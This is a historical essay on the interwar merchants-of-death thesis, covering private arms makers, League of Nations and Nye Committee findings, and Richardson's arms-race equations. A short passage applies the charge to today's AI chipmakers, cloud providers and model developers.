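# The merchants-of-death thesis: private arms makers, arms races and AI companies

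## The accusation against private arms makers

The merchants-of-death thesis is the claim that private arms makers cause arms races or wars in pursuit of profit. An arms race here means a build-up in which two or more states each expand or improve their armaments largely because the others do. The thesis had its widest following in Britain, France and the United States in the 1930s, as Europe began to rearm after the First World War, and its targets were a few very large engineering firms. People at the time called the firms' business "private manufacture", to distinguish it from the work of state arsenals and dockyards, and many wanted governments to abolish it. Critics now bring a similar charge against companies that build and sell artificial intelligence.

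### The firms, and why states needed them

Critics most often named Krupp in Germany, Vickers and Armstrongs in Britain, Schneider in France and Škoda in Austria-Hungary. The historian Jonathan Grant, in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, describes Krupp as the largest company in Germany and the largest arms firm in the world by 1914, though war material made up only 54 percent of its output in the last financial year before the war. Krupp had supplied fifty-two countries before the war, according to *Arms and the Men*, a long 1934 article in the American business magazine Fortune. Schneider had some 12,000 workers when the war began, and Škoda had 9,600 in 1913. Armstrongs, at Elswick on the Tyne, built warships as well as guns for countries including Chile, Italy and China.

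Governments had made cannon for centuries before they began buying them from steel companies. In *How Europe Armed for War* (1916), the British socialist J. T. Walton Newbold explained this change in largely technical terms. Improved gunpowder burst bronze guns, and iron was almost useless, so modern guns needed exceptionally tough steel. Private manufacturers, whose main customers were railways, knew how to make it. Krupp funded his early gun experiments by selling locomotive tyres and a patent for iron spoons. Navies came to depend on the same steelmakers because each improvement in shells required better armour plate, and vice versa.

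Prussia, France and Britain came to depend on private arms makers in different ways. Prussia had no great national cannon foundry, and Newbold thought Krupp had worked to keep the state arsenal at Spandau from becoming one. France relied on state foundries until they failed in the war of 1870–71 with Germany, and the government turned to private works. Schneider delivered more than twenty batteries of field guns in five months. In Britain, the state's works at Woolwich and a private works at Elswick both made William Armstrong's new gun from 1859 to 1862. Then the War Department, unhappy with the gun, ended the agreement. That decision helped make the Elswick company one of the world's great arms exporters, because the company then started selling to foreign governments as well as its own.

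State arsenals survived, and in France they employed 38,000 workers on the eve of the First World War, compared with 12,500 in private armament factories, by Grant's figures. By 1918, private plants employed roughly 80 percent of France's 1.675 million armament workers.

A state needs to expand its arms output enormously when war comes, and The Spectator (1934), which disliked private arms manufacture, conceded that governments saved a good deal of money if private capital maintained the spare plant in peacetime. But a firm with that much plant has to find work for it. Home orders came in bursts, so the firms sold abroad, and Grant finds that contracts from Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states were crucial to keeping the western and central European suppliers going. The whole accusation rests on this incentive, since a company with expensive, specialised capacity does better when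 foreign governments feel they need weapons.

### From wartime pacifists to the League of Nations

Critics had attacked the arms trade before 1914, but the war gave them a much larger audience. In *The War That Will End War*, H. G. Wells called it an "incalculable folly" to have let private men profit from preparations for war. He was thinking mainly of Germany's arms interests. The women's peace congress that met under Jane Addams at The Hague in 1915 called the profits of the great arms factories "a powerful hindrance to the abolition of war". This was a careful claim, since something can hinder the abolition of war without starting wars. Newbold was more careful still. He blamed the war on rivalry between states seeking world dominion and the resources that came with it, and treated the arms firms as part of that system.

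The victors then wrote the complaint into a treaty. In Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the members agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections". The article required the League's Council to advise on how to prevent the "evil effects", with due regard for members that could not make their own weapons. The proviso mattered because most countries had no arms maker like Krupp. If private firms stopped selling, those countries would have to ask the government of a larger power for arms.

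In 1921 a League commission drew up a list of complaints. As Grant summarises it, arms firms stood accused of causing wars, using political influence to win orders, forming "rings" to exploit their home governments, and bribing their way to foreign orders. (An arms ring is an agreement among arms firms to share markets or fix prices.)

People soon gave the list more authority than its compilers had. When a member of parliament asked in 1926 what the British government would do about the commission's condemnation of private manufacture, a minister replied that the report merely tabulated objections raised in various quarters and expressed no opinion on their force (Hansard, 1926). A widely circulated pamphlet, *The Secret International*, later stated that the commission had reached six conclusions against the system. The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, corrected this in the Commons in April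 1934. He said that the report set out considerations on both sides, that he could find no reference in it to any evidence having been heard, and that the commission had felt unable to recommend either abolition or particular controls (Hansard, 1934). Simon was not a disinterested witness. Fortune had just named him among the prominent holders of shares in Vickers or allied concerns in 1932, though it noted that he had since sold them. But he was reading from the report, and his account matches the minister's 1926 answer. The 1921 list is good evidence of what people believed about arms firms after the war, but it is not a finding that they were right.

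By then public interest had faded and revived. Grant dates the lull from the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which France and Germany accepted their common border. A peaceful settlement of Europe's quarrels began to look possible, and the optimism lasted until Germany walked out of the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933 and then rearmed openly.

### The phrase and the exposés

The phrase "merchant of death" dates from just before the revival. In March 1932 the French journalist Xavier de Hauteclocque published an article in the magazine *Le Crapouillot* about Sir Basil Zaharoff, the most notorious salesman at Vickers, and called him "le magnat de la mort subite", the magnate of sudden death. An American magazine, *The Living Age*, published a translation that May under the title "Zaharoff, Merchant of Death". In 1934 two American writers published a bestseller titled *Merchants of Death*.

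Interest in the subject surged in 1933, partly because many politicians had by then come to agree with Sir Edward Grey, British Foreign Secretary in 1914, who wrote afterwards that great armaments "lead inevitably to war". Grey was writing about states, but a reader who agreed with him and also believed that private firms were behind the growth of armaments would naturally conclude that the firms were behind wars. That conclusion depends on both premises, but the exposés dealt almost entirely with the one about the firms.

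The first of these books was *The Bloody Traffic* (1933), by the British socialist Fenner Brockway. He retold the old Zaharoff stories and added an account of how a poor country could be led to buy weapons it could not afford. A salesman arranges the order, foreign banks lend the money, the banks ask their own government to guarantee the loan, and that government gains influence over the buyer. A memo from inside an arms firm supports part of this account. In October 1918 Zaharoff advised Vickers to send agents to the new states of eastern Europe as soon as they became independent and to arrange their first government loans, from which Vickers would "of course be paid" for the weapons they ordered. He expected those states to arm whatever the great powers said, so the memo shows a firm planning to finance and capture demand that it thought was coming anyway.

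Fortune's article followed in March 1934 and reached people unlikely to buy a socialist pamphlet. It put the cost of killing a soldier in the World War at about $25,000, and said much of that became profit for the armament maker. It said the industry had two axioms, to prolong war and to disturb peace. The article described a web of mines, smelters, banks and holding companies controlled by a few men whose power in some ways exceeded the state's. But it denied that Europe had anything deserving the name "Armament Ring", in the sense of a group of men plotting the next war in a soundproof room. The Harvard Crimson's *Arms and the Men*, which reprints part of the article, includes the passage that calls the French arms makers "conspirators" but warns against reading the word melodramatically.

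George Seldes's *Iron, Blood and Profits* came out within weeks of *Merchants of Death*, by H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen, which the Book-of-the-Month Club selected (Time 1934). *Vickers Accused by Author of Book*, an April 1934 news report in Papers Past, relays Seldes's claim that Vickers had helped to arm the Turks who then killed Australian and New Zealand troops at the Dardanelles. In France, attacks on wartime profiteers had begun with an article by Jean Galtier-Boissière in October 1933. By the time Philip Noel-Baker, a British disarmament campaigner, published *The Private Manufacture of Armaments* in 1937, the outcry had led to official inquiries in Washington (the Nye Committee) and London (a Royal Commission).

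These were works of journalism and politics. Few of the writers had seen a firm's internal files, and some of what they printed was wrong. Fortune, and later Engelbrecht and Hanighen, alleged that Škoda, under French control, had helped to pay for Hitler's rise, but Grant reports that no evidence has since supported this. He also doubts that Schneider, which bought a majority of Škoda's shares in 1919, controlled the company in the way that nearly everyone assumed. Overall, he judges that the gist of the complaints (bribery, corruption and the desire to keep factories working) may be about right, but that the specifics were often inaccurate or missing.

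### What Engelbrecht and Hanighen argued

The historian T. Hunt Tooley thinks *Merchants of Death* is perhaps the best-known piece of the interwar campaign, but people often credit it with a cruder argument than it contains. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, summarises it as arguing that arms manufacturers and bankers manipulated the United States into the First World War to protect their profits. The chapter it excerpts does lean that way. By the book's figures, American munitions exports rose from $40 million in 1914 to $1.29 billion in 1916, and munitions shares fell by 5 to 40 percent whenever there was talk of peace. These figures establish a motive, but they don't show that anyone with that motive changed a decision in Washington.

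Engelbrecht and Hanighen explicitly denied that munitions makers were the sole cause of American entry into the war, as The American Conservative points out in *Merchants of Death* (2021), though they did call the arms merchants a growing menace to peace. Their general view was the opposite of what their title suggests. In *The Merchants of Death* (1934), they wrote that "the war system created the arms industry". They reasoned that, since every constitution leaves the power to make war with governments or the people's representatives, the root of the trouble must lie in popular nationalism and militarism. In a closing passage, which the Waipa Post in New Zealand published in *The Way Out* (1934), they concluded that attempts to deal with the arms makers in isolation, whether by nationalisation or by international control, were "almost certain to fail".

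The historian Harry Elmer Barnes made the same point in his preface, which appears in Spanish in Engelbrecht and Hanighen's *Los comerciantes de la muerte* (2022). Barnes thought that pacifists who presented arms makers as the main threat to peace indirectly harmed their own cause, because they obscured stronger forces such as patriotism and imperialism. He also thought American bankers had done more to promote war between 1914 and 1917 than arms makers ever had.

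The book's opening example shows both the appeal and the weakness of its method. In 1930 the Navy League, a patriotic lobby, opposed a treaty limiting the American, British and Japanese fleets. Engelbrecht and Hanighen used a 1916 speech in Congress to identify the League's founders, eighteen men and one company. The company, Midvale Steel, had sold the government more than $20 million of armour plate, and several of the men had similar interests. These interests are a fair reason to distrust the League's advice, but the Senate ratified the treaty despite the League's opposition.

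### Separate claims, and two strengths of claim

The accusation combines at least four claims: that firms cause wars, speed up arms races, corrupt officials, and overcharge their own governments. Proving any one of these would not prove the others.

Evidence of corruption is probably the easiest to find, since bribes leave traces in ledgers and letters. But a bribe may decide which firm gets an order without affecting whether the country orders anything. The historian Clive Trebilcock, whom Grant cites, argued in 1970 that bribery had more to do with the countries the firms were selling in than with the fact that they sold arms. Evidence of overcharging comes from accounts. French parliamentary investigators put the 1916 profit of the aircraft-engine maker Gnome et Rhône at 33.6 million francs, when the company had reported 14.3 million. That is a scandal, but high prices fit poorly with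 the claim about arms races, because a navy on a fixed budget gets fewer ships when each one costs more.

Newbold's story about Armstrong is a strong example for critics who say that private arms makers fuel arms races. Armstrong's firm built a fast cruiser, the *Esmeralda*, for Chile. He then declared indignantly in public that no ship in the British fleet could catch her, escape her or fight her successfully. The Admiralty soon bought most of the guns and mountings for an improved version from his firm. This suggests that the speech influenced the Admiralty, but it may have bought something similar a year or two later anyway. The claim about races depends heavily on whether such purchases would have happened without the arms makers' efforts.

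The most far-reaching accusation concerns war. The Spectator asserted in May 1934 that the private manufacturer "and no one else" was keeping the war between Bolivia and Paraguay going. That assertion covers how long the war lasted but not why it began. A month later, in a review of *Merchants of Death*, The Spectator called the arms makers' activities incidental to the anarchy between governments, but still judged their trade far more dangerous than the trade in poisonous drugs.

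The thesis has a strong form, in which the race or war would not have happened without the firms, and a weak form, in which the firms made an existing rivalry faster, more expensive or harder to settle. Engelbrecht and Hanighen held something close to the weak form, while Fortune moved between the two within a single article. The two forms can overlap, since a rivalry that has become harder to settle may end in a war that diplomats would otherwise have prevented. But they call for different evidence. The strong form requires a case in which a government would have stayed at peace, or not armed at all, had the firm not existed. The weak form requires only a case in which a firm's actions made an arms programme start earlier or grow larger, or caused an arms limit to fail.

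Critics now apply the charge to four kinds of AI company. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors used to train and run large AI models, mostly to cloud companies and model developers but also to governments. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to model developers, other businesses and public agencies. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models to consumers, companies and governments. Defence software firms such as Palantir sell systems for analysing intelligence and planning operations to armed forces and security agencies.

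## How a supplier could speed up an arms race

A private arms maker could speed up an arms race by exaggerating a rival country's strength, selling to that rival, weakening limits on armament, or pressing its home government to buy more than it otherwise would. The Nye Committee (1936), the US Senate inquiry into the munitions industry, found an example of each.

Presenting a rival's strength or intentions as greater than the evidence supports is now called threat inflation. The essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* defines it as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analyst would. Something close to it was ordinary sales talk in the interwar arms trade. The Nye Committee found that travelling salesmen constantly offered governments something "more dangerous and more deadly than ever before" and added that the potential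 enemy was buying it or would be. Some of these warnings were presumably true and therefore not threat inflation, though true warnings may sell just as many guns.

A firm can increase one government's demand for weapons by selling to its rival, and it doesn't need to exaggerate the threat because the rival's new weapons are real. When China had competing governments at Nanking and Canton, Boeing's agent sold ten planes to Canton and reported from Nanking that the sale was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here". The company replied that the Canton deal was worth closing just for its effect on Nanking.

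A supplier can weaken limits on arms simply by causing delay. In 1924, while governments were considering a proposal to control the international arms trade, the Belgian licensee of the American gunmaker Colt suggested dragging out the arguments to "wear out the bodies occupied with this question".

Suppliers often pressed the home government through associations. The committee found that the Navy League had at times taken money from people connected with navy supplies, and had worked with naval officers to defeat congressmen who opposed its views. A firm can also press its government without mentioning a rival, for example by pointing to the jobs in its shipyard.

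### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. He published them in 1919, and they reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Richardson cited Grey's remark that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and put the idea into mathematical form:

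dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the armaments of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The number k measures reaction, or how much a country adds each year for every unit its rival has. The number a measures restraint, since existing weapons are expensive and tiring to maintain. The last term, g, is standing demand, or what a country would add each year even if neither side had any weapons. Richardson called it grievance and let it be negative for a contented country.

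Richardson also let the two countries have different values of k, a and g. The version above gives both the same values to make the arithmetic easier. He made much the same simplification when he tested the equations on the alliances of 1914.

If the two countries are identical and a is larger than k, their armaments stop changing when each has g/(a − k) units. If k is as large as a and standing demand is positive, the reaction to the rival cancels all the restraint, and both sides keep arming without end.

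Suppose that k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10. Each country then settles at 20 units. At that level, it adds 10 units a year in reaction to its rival and 10 from standing demand, while restraint removes 20. These numbers and the changes in the table below are illustrative. In the table, the supplier's home is country A.

| What the supplier does | Change in the equations | Country A | Country B | Combined |
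|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Makes A see B's arms as 40% larger | k = 0.7 for A | 26 | 23 | 49 |
| Makes both see the other's arms as 40% larger | k = 0.7 for both | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Makes both see double | k = 1 for both | No stable level | No stable level | No limit |
| Creates 5 extra units of demand in B | g = 15 for B | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Weakens restraint in both | a = 0.8 for both | 33 | 33 | 67 |
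| Gets both governments to want slightly more | g = 12 for both | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Exaggeration goes into k because a government that sees 28 units where there are 20 reacts as if there were 28. Nobody misleads country B in the table's second row, but B still ends up with 23, because the extra weapons that A buys are real and B reacts to them. A's false belief about B has become partly true. (If the supplier exaggerates the rival's hostility and leaves its weapons out of it, the change belongs in g.)

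When a supplier sells 5 units to the rival, B, country A responds by adding 2.5, B then adds 1.25, and so on. The initial sale and the reactions add up to 10 units, of which 3.3 are in A, where the same supplier may well sell them. The same chain of reactions follows if the supplier creates the initial demand at home.

This calculation assumes that the extra demand lasts. A single delivery of 5 units on top of what B would have bought anyway would have a much smaller effect, raising A's level by about 1 unit at most before both countries drifted back to 20. In these equations, a firm that sells a country one surplus battleship therefore has less effect on the arms race than one that helps set up a lasting naval programme with its own officers and dockyards.

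The same increase in k also has a much larger effect when the rivalry is already tense. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 on both sides raises the level at which each country settles from 20 to 25, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises that level from 50 to 100. As long as k stays below a, a supplier can only raise the level at which an existing rivalry settles, which is the weak form of the merchants-of-death thesis. For the strong form, a supplier would have to raise k to a or above, so that a rivalry that would have settled never does, or create standing demand between countries that had none.

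Slow reactions can also cause instability. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version of the model in which each side responds to earlier levels of armament, because intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction take time. They prove that an otherwise stable balance becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold, and that this threshold is a third of what an earlier analysis had claimed. By their formula, the balance at 20 is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 1.05 years. If each side overestimates the other's arms by 40 percent, the limit falls to about 0.92 years. Exaggeration therefore raises the level of armament and leaves governments less time to respond before their armaments start to swing up and down.

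### Where the model falls short

Governments choose what to buy, but Richardson's equations leave out that choice. He wrote that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A cabinet that does stop to think may check a salesman's figures, decide that it can live with a stronger neighbour, or offer a treaty. It also has a budget, which the equations represent only through the coefficient *a*.

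The numbers are also hard to measure. Smith points out that the coefficient *a* could stand for the fatigue Richardson had in mind, the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, but a supplier would have to do something quite different to change *a*. A naval treaty fits none of these readings well. It usually sets a ceiling on ships, whereas *a* represents a continuous drag that grows with the size of the fleet, so lowering *a* only roughly represents what happens when a treaty fails.

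It is also hard to tell k from g. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggressive intentions, according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes on his work. An observer who confuses the two will misjudge what a supplier could achieve, because a government that reacts strongly to its rival is easier to frighten than one that would arm anyway.

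It is also unclear what x and y should measure. If they are military budgets, an arms ring that fixes prices raises x without adding any ships. The choice is even harder for artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, although the competition could include a race in military uses.

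Even small changes to the equations can alter the conclusions about suppliers. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) examines a version in which each side responds to increases in the other's armaments and ignores the existing stock. As long as each side answers an increase with a smaller one, both return to their own base levels. In that version, a supplier who exaggerates the rival's build-up by 40 percent can cause a temporary surge but no lasting change, provided that the exaggerated responses are still smaller than the increases that prompt them. Whether a scare has lasting effects therefore depends on whether governments react to the rival's existing arsenal or to additions to it, and in practice they probably react to both.

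Richardson's own test shows how little can be learned from spending figures alone. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The amount above £195 million, the level at which his fitted line implied no growth, more than doubled every year. He called the fit marvellously good, but it rested on only four points. Smith also explains that exponential growth could equally come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, a network of armed services, contractors and politicians with a shared interest in military spending, even if no country reacted to its rival.

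Later statistical work has found few clear cases of countries reacting to each other's military spending. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers and found that in most pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. India and Pakistan showed signs of a stable pattern of reaction from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that it seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

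These results count more heavily against some of a supplier's possible methods than others. If k is close to zero, exaggerating the rival's arms achieves little, and selling to the rival doesn't stimulate orders at home. A firm can still succeed by pressing its own government to buy more, because that pressure works through g. Weak evidence of reaction therefore counts against the idea of a race, but contractors may still inflate military budgets.

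### What would show that a firm mattered

Since spending figures can't settle the matter, the evidence has to come from particular decisions. Political scientists who study lobbying face the same difficulty. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) finds shortcomings in three approaches to measuring influence: tracing how a decision was made, asking people who they think had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted.

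The records of the people who made the decision are usually the best place to start. A firm's own files can show what it intended, and sometimes what it did, but an agent who wants a commission has good reason to claim credit. A ministry's internal minutes and drafts are more convincing, especially if they show that an estimate of the rival's strength changed after a firm supplied a figure, or that officials wanted a smaller order and gave way. For Armstrong's cruiser *Esmeralda*, the useful document would be an internal paper showing what the Admiralty's designers wanted before Armstrong made his speech.

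Such records also help to separate the influence of firms from that of other people with similar motives. A chapter published by the Cato Institute argues that American leaders exaggerate threats to win support for ambitious foreign policies, and that national security organisations do so to protect their prerogatives. If an admiral was already overstating the size of the enemy fleet, a shipbuilder who repeated the claim may have added nothing. The researcher needs to know who produced the estimate and whether the government would have believed it without the firm.

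Timing is easier to establish. A campaign that began after the cabinet had approved a programme can't have caused the approval, though it may have protected the programme from later cuts. Timing is much less useful for showing that a campaign did raise spending, because firms lobby hardest when they expect an order. If spending rose after a campaign, the firm may only have known that the order was likely.

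Exposés mostly collect cases in which lobbying succeeded, so it is important to consider failures too, such as the Navy League's attempt to stop the 1930 naval treaty. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 policy issues in the United States for *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Leech and Pfaff, returning to the same study, note that in most cases the groups with the most money were not the most likely to win. These issues were not arms contracts, which may involve only one buyer and two or three sellers, so the findings are at most a warning against assuming that the richest side wins. They may also understate how successfully a firm can oppose new arms limits. Such a firm typically wants policy to stay as it is, and the high failure rate of campaigns for change would then help it.

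A firm may also get what it wants without asking. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how far interest groups achieve their goals without active lobbying. A government that depends on a single maker of armour plate might keep it in business without being asked, and a search for lobbying letters or meetings would then find none.

It also matters whether another firm would have done the same thing. If Krupp would have sold a country the guns that Vickers sold it, the Vickers sale made no difference to the race, though private manufacture as a whole may have. Races between states that got their weapons from state-owned producers help test whether private manufacture speeds up races, because private profit can't explain their pace.

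## The Nye Committee, 1934–36

In April 1934 the United States Senate set up a seven-senator committee to investigate the munitions industry. The committee could compel arms makers to testify and hand over their letters. Earlier commissions had nothing like that power, according to The American Conservative. The committee's evidence was therefore much better than anything in the exposés, although the senators and staff who collected it were hardly neutral.

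### How the inquiry began

The idea for the investigation came from the peace movement. Dorothy Detzer, executive secretary of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, had lobbied Congress for years to investigate the arms industry. She and Senator George Norris of Nebraska, who sympathised but felt too old to lead the work himself, went through a list of all 96 senators and crossed off names until only Gerald Nye of North Dakota remained. Nye was an anti-monopoly Republican who, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, had won respect for his work on the Teapot Dome investigation. He turned Detzer down at first.

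Nye submitted a resolution for an investigation of arms makers in February 1934. Key Pittman, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, disliked the idea, so it went to the Military Affairs Committee, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. Senators eventually combined it with an earlier proposal from Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, who wanted to take the profits out of war. When Congress was about to approve $470 million for 102 new ships, Nye proposed an amendment capping profits at 8 percent of each warship's cost and giving half the work to government yards. On 12 April the Senate agreed to a special committee so that he would withdraw the amendment, which cleared the way for the naval bill.

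President Franklin Roosevelt backed the committee the following month. In *Message to the Senate on the Manufacture of Arms and Munitions*, Roosevelt (1934) asked senators to support it generously and promised the cooperation of the executive departments. He also said that the "mad race in armament" threatened peace, and that this threat was due "in no small measure" to the uncontrolled activities of arms makers and merchants. This claim is close to the weak form of the merchants-of-death thesis, and Roosevelt made it more than three months before the first witness appeared.

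According to the Senate Historical Office, Nye promised that the investigation would show war and preparation for war to be "a matter of profit for the few". Detzer was allowed to choose the chief investigator and picked Stephen Raushenbush, who already believed the thesis.

Public criticism was by then affecting the companies too. The American Conservative recounts that in May 1934 the explosives maker du Pont broke off talks with European gunpowder producers about a formal agreement, because its officials feared that people would accuse them of joining together "to foment wars".

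### Subpoenas and hearings

The committee's mandate covered the structure of the industry, control of the arms traffic, laws to take the profit out of war, and the possibility of a government monopoly of arms manufacture. Between September 1934 and February 1936 it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. The National Archives holds 160 feet of its records, including papers the committee subpoenaed or otherwise obtained from munitions companies, shipyards, banks and government departments. The Treasury supplied information from the tax returns of some companies and individuals. The published hearings and reports run to almost 20,000 pages.

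The committee's main targets were du Pont, the submarine builder Electric Boat, Colt, the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, the big naval shipyards and the bank J. P. Morgan & Company. Most of them were not large arms makers by European standards. TIME's *Men of Arms*, a report on the opening of the hearings, repeated Fortune's view that American munitions makers were very minor compared with European ones. While the committee was sitting, military contracts brought in less than 1 percent of sales at du Pont and at Bethlehem Steel, which owned one of the shipyards.

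Time reported that the first hearings caused so much diplomatic offence in Latin America and Britain that the senators hurriedly suspended them. By February 1936 the committee was withholding the names of some agents and of the country where they worked, because it feared political trouble there. It also based several findings on official documents that it chose not to publish. These decisions were understandable, but they leave readers unable to check part of the committee's case.

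### What the committee found

All the committee's members agreed to the general findings in the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), but they split over whether to nationalise the industry. The report is dated 24 February 1936, which was the Senate's "legislative day", a period that continues until the chamber adjourns and can last for weeks. A library's catalogue entry for the U.S. Senate's *Munitions industry* (1935), the full set of seven reports, gives the calendar date as 20 April.

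The first of the committee's seven groups of findings covers the nature of the companies. Almost none of them made only military goods. Many of the largest suppliers to the army and navy, such as General Electric and General Motors, worked mainly for civilian customers, while Colt and the aviation companies sold most of their output to the armed services. The army made its own rifles, cartridges and field artillery, and the navy built half of its battleships.

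The committee was much harsher on sales methods. It found that, "almost without exception", the American companies it investigated had at times resorted to "questionable favors and commissions" that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their close friends. One Colt agent wrote that the trade brought out "the most despicable side of human nature". The committee accepted that European firms did the same and in many cases had apparently set the standard of competition. It also accepted that the heads of some American companies had apparently not known what their agents were doing.

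This is strong evidence of corruption because it comes from the companies' own correspondence. The committee then tried to connect the corruption to arms races. It reasoned that officials who can always expect a bribe from an arms seller will be less interested in peace than in more weapons, and that an unusually large sale to one country, with or without a bribe, frightens its neighbours into buying too. The first claim is plausible, but a bribe may only decide which firm gets the order. The second is the familiar pattern of a country responding to a rival's real weapons, and the committee drew its examples mostly from South America.

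Under the third heading, on peace efforts, the committee reported that it had no record of any munitions company helping any proposal to limit armaments, but that some had opposed almost every such proposal, including through an agent whom American shipbuilders paid to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927.

The committee found that the American government had actively supported the companies' foreign sales, which fits awkwardly with the image of private firms corrupting an innocent state. The War, Navy and Commerce Departments, and even the State Department, had given this support, sometimes for goods that would be made in England or Italy. American naval missions in Brazil and Peru had helped the sellers considerably. The War Department encouraged firms to export modern equipment because it wanted them to stay in business until the next war, and it put this ahead of keeping secrets.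 A General Ruggles thought it "vastly more important" for du Pont to continue making military propellants than to protect the manufacturing process.

The committee recognized that the armed services often helped a company develop an improvement, which presumably gave the United States an advantage, and that the company then had to sell the improvement abroad to remain solvent. Other countries gained the same advantage, so the United States was giving up its lead to preserve the firms that had produced it. This could happen without any salesman deceiving anybody, because the government had decided to rely on private capacity without paying for all of it in peacetime. The committee blamed the companies for constantly pressing the War Department to release new equipment, but it also reported that the department had its own reasons to agree.

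The sixth heading was international agreements. An American company would typically license an allied foreign company to make and sell its products in certain parts of the world, and the two would agree more or less definitely on prices and occasionally share profits. In effect, the committee wrote, "the world is partitioned by parties at interest". These agreements resembled the arms rings alleged between the wars, but they could also spread weapons technology to places where an exporter could not legally send the finished product. The committee found that licences to countries under an embargo, such as Germany, nullified the embargo in practice. It recalled that German submarines had used Electric Boat patents in the First World War.

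The most serious case of companies keeping silent also involved Germany. The Treaty of Versailles prohibited Germany from making or exporting arms, but German companies began producing and exporting military powder in 1924. Du Pont and the British Nobel company knew, but nobody told the State Department. Du Pont's officials explained that the British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations.

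Sales of goods with both civilian and military uses were harder to judge. TIME's *Men of Arms (Cont'd)* reported that United Aircraft's business in Germany rose from $272,000 in 1933 to $1,445,000 in the first eight months of 1934. Most of the largest purchases were unmounted engines. The committee promptly concluded that the company was helping Germany to rearm. United's officials replied that they had not understood the sales to be for military purposes, and an aircraft engine can power either a civilian or a military plane. The committee had the same difficulty with its last topic, the chemical industry. It found that no government had established effective control over civilian plants that could make explosives and gas.

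### Whether arms makers started wars

The committee answered the central accusation under its fourth heading, the effect of armaments on peace. It said the evidence did not show that any war had started "solely because of" the actions of munitions makers and their agents. But it added that wars rarely have a single cause, and that it was "against the peace of the world" to leave "selfishly interested organizations" free "to goad and frighten nations into military activity".

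The first half of this finding does not clear the arms makers, although people often cite it as an acquittal. Suppose two countries would go to war only if they had both a border dispute and a shipment of new guns. The arms maker would not have started that war solely by its own activities, but the war would not have happened without the guns. The word "solely" therefore leaves the strong form of the thesis open. The finding is not evidence for the strong form either, because the committee did not identify a war that a government would have avoided if a particular firm had not existed.

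The committee asserted something like the weak form of the thesis, but it wavered over how strongly to put it. It found that some companies had "occasionally" had opportunities to intensify people's fears of their neighbours and had profited from them. A paragraph later, it described frightening customers with the enemy's purchases as the salesmen's "constant message". It had gone further still in its findings on sales methods, warning that the chain of fear and new orders would end in economic collapse or war. Its examples, which included a shipyard president who asked a publisher to reprint a discredited story about Japan, support the cautious version better than the sweeping one.

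The committee also could not subpoena the ministry files that would show why foreign governments, the main buyers in these cases, bought arms. The senators themselves thought European arms makers mattered more to the peace of the western world than the American trade with South America or China, but left investigating those firms to future commissions "with full powers" in Europe.

Pierre du Pont, whose family firm had supplied 40 percent of the Allies' propellant powder in the First World War, gave the committee the best reply to the accusation. He said no industry can survive on war, because wars end abruptly and a company that has expanded to supply them is left with factories it cannot use. This is a good reason for a manufacturer not to want a war, but a much weaker reason not to want an arms race, since two nervous governments that order every year for twenty years are the steady customers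 he said wartime could not provide.

### Loans to the Allies and the war of 1917

The committee also investigated the claim that loans and arms sales had drawn the United States into the First World War. This was mainly an accusation against bankers. The United States had almost no arms industry in 1914, and the committee found no evidence that munitions makers had more lobbyists or influence in Washington than other special interests at the time of the war.

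When war broke out in Europe, Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan opposed loans to any of the countries fighting. In January 1915 the British government made J. P. Morgan & Company its purchasing agent in the United States, and the French did the same in May. The Allies soon needed credit to pay for what Morgan was buying. President Woodrow Wilson's administration relaxed the policy in stages, and in October 1915 Morgan arranged a loan of $500 million to Britain and France. The committee questioned the bank about this period in January 1936. The U.S. Senate's *Munitions industry* (1937) contains some of these hearings.

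By the figures usually quoted, Americans lent Britain and its allies about $2.3 billion before the United States entered the war, roughly 85 times the $27 million or so they lent Germany. American exports of war material to Europe in the same period came to more than $2 billion, according to EBSCO.

Nye said it would be unfair to claim that Morgan had taken the country to war to save its investment. He argued that the bankers were "in the heart and center of a system" that made war inevitable, and he put most of the blame on Wilson for allowing credit to the Allies. On this view, the system led to war without any banker having to ask for it. Credit paid for Allied orders, the orders made American industry prosperous, and a government that depended on that prosperity could no longer stay neutral without endangering it.

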